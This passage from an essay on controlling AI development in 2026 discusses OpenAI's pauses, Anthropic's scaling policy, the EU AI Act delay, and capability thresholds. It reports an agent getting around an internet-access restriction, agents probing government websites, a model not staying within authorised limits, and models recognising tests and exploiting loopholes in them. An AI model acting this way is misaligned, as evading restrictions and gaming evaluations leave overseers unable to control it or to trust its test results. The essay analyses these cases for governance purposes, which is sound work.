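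On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

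These decisions are evidence against the claim that control always comes too late. OpenAI stopped a major product in weeks, while the United States took decades to begin removing lead from petrol. But each company controlled only its own models. On 30 September, days after OpenAI announced its second pause, Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

Anthropic had already changed its policy because of this problem. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the February 2026 version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of a race, in which holding back helps only if rivals do the same. Anthropic still paused some work in August, but the weaker promise gave outsiders less reason to rely on the company to stop.

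In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, so it could not impose penalties that would make restraint the best choice for every company.

European legislators postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. An amending law, in force from 27 July 2026, moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The European Commission had argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed. The delay may produce better rules, but it gives companies and public services up to 16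 more months to become dependent on systems the duties would have covered.

The experts Ojanen and colleagues surveyed in 2024 largely agreed that enforcement would matter more to the Act's future than its scope or technical details. Few of them came from industry, but the postponement supports their point. The same amending law added bans, effective from December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Legislators acted faster where they could already see the harm and almost nobody defended the product.

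### Capability thresholds

Many developers hope to avoid acting too early or too late by using capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It tests its models for that ability and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025.

This is an attempt at corrigible control. The company doesn't have to predict when a model will become dangerous, and it avoids expensive safeguards until it needs them. It also chooses its response in advance, when a rule may be easier to agree on than just before a profitable release. Some plans reverse the burden of proof by requiring evidence of safety before release, as Kelsey did with thalidomide.

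Thresholds need less foresight but more reliable measurement. They work only if:

1. somebody has named the dangerous ability in advance;
2. tests detect the ability when a model has it;
3. the company tests often enough to notice before the model passes the dangerous level;
4. the company does what it promised.

The second condition has become harder to meet. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in tests. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability, and a test detects the ability 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, it still has about an 8% chance of being dangerous (0.06/0.76). If the model can often recognise tests, so that detection falls to 50%, the chance after a pass rises to about 18% because the test is less informative, even though the model is no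 more dangerous than before.

The third condition depends on how quickly an AI's abilities grow. If an ability doubles every four months and a company tests every six, the ability can grow to about 2.8 times its earlier level between tests. The company would have to set its threshold at about a third of the dangerous level to be sure of noticing in time. These figures are also invented, and they assume that the company can measure the ability on a scale.

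Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, show how difficult that assumption is. They define a capability–control gap,

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do at time *t* and the second for people's ability to understand, monitor and stop them. If the first grows faster, the gap widens. But they concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can actually do the subtraction. A wider gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate either, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with. A threshold for a single ability is easier to measure than the whole gap, though a model may then cross a line that nobody has drawn.

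In 2026, OpenAI's thresholds led it to restrict GPT-6 Astra but not to keep it off the market. In February, the company had treated an model as reaching its "high" level for cybersecurity, partly as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "critical", and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. It confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September and two days later began releasing a version that refused advanced hacking requests. The move from "high" to "critical" took only about seven months, which left little time to develop new safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, so the tests that thresholds require can themselves be dangerous.

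### How AI differs from earlier technologies

AI's speed mostly makes control harder, because laws and evidence fall behind. Clarke and Whittlestone add that AI could accelerate other sciences, so regulators might also have less time to deal with new drugs or pathogens. But some of AI's harms appear quickly, so people can notice them sooner. Skin cancer killed X-ray workers only decades later, whereas OpenAI traced the July attack to its agents within days. This advantage doesn't extend to slower effects, such as a gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI.

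Generality also makes control harder. Regulators could ban CFCs in spray cans without affecting medicine, but a model that helps a student with chemistry may also help someone make a poison. A restriction strong enough to stop the second use may make the model less useful for the first. This difficulty is partly offset because a developer who corrects a general model improves it for every customer at once.

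Regulators' main advantage is that they have few developers to watch, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Chesterman notes that these companies make many of the important decisions about what to build and when to release it, but that states retain power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. He wants governments to set red lines, in particular against AI that people could not contain. He is not optimistic that they will, because major international institutions have usually been created after a crisis. His example of swifter action is the Montreal agreement on CFCs, which also involved a fairly small group of producers. Those producers had substitutes to sell, though, while AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable AI.

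This advantage is smaller for open-weight models. Once the weights are released, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model without the developer's consent, so regulators have to apply a rule to thousands of users instead of five companies.

Collingridge could treat the early stage of a technology as safe because people knew little about it but had not yet done much damage with it. AI systems that act on their own weaken this assumption. An AI agent may cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it, so developers need strong controls when they know least about it. But agents work through computers that can record what they do. By the end of August, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, had published investigations of the July attack with far more detail than anyone could have collected about an X-ray operator's daily exposure.

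Of the ways AI differs from earlier technologies, its use in its own development has the fewest precedents. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. METR's October assessment, based on other evidence, also found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. If this continues, regulators will have less time between one generation of models and the next. AI can also speed up safety research, but companies may find it easier to automate work with a clear score, such as improving a test result, than the work of establishing that a model is safe. If a developer relies on its newest models for safety research, pausing them also slows the work it needs to finish before it can safely resume.
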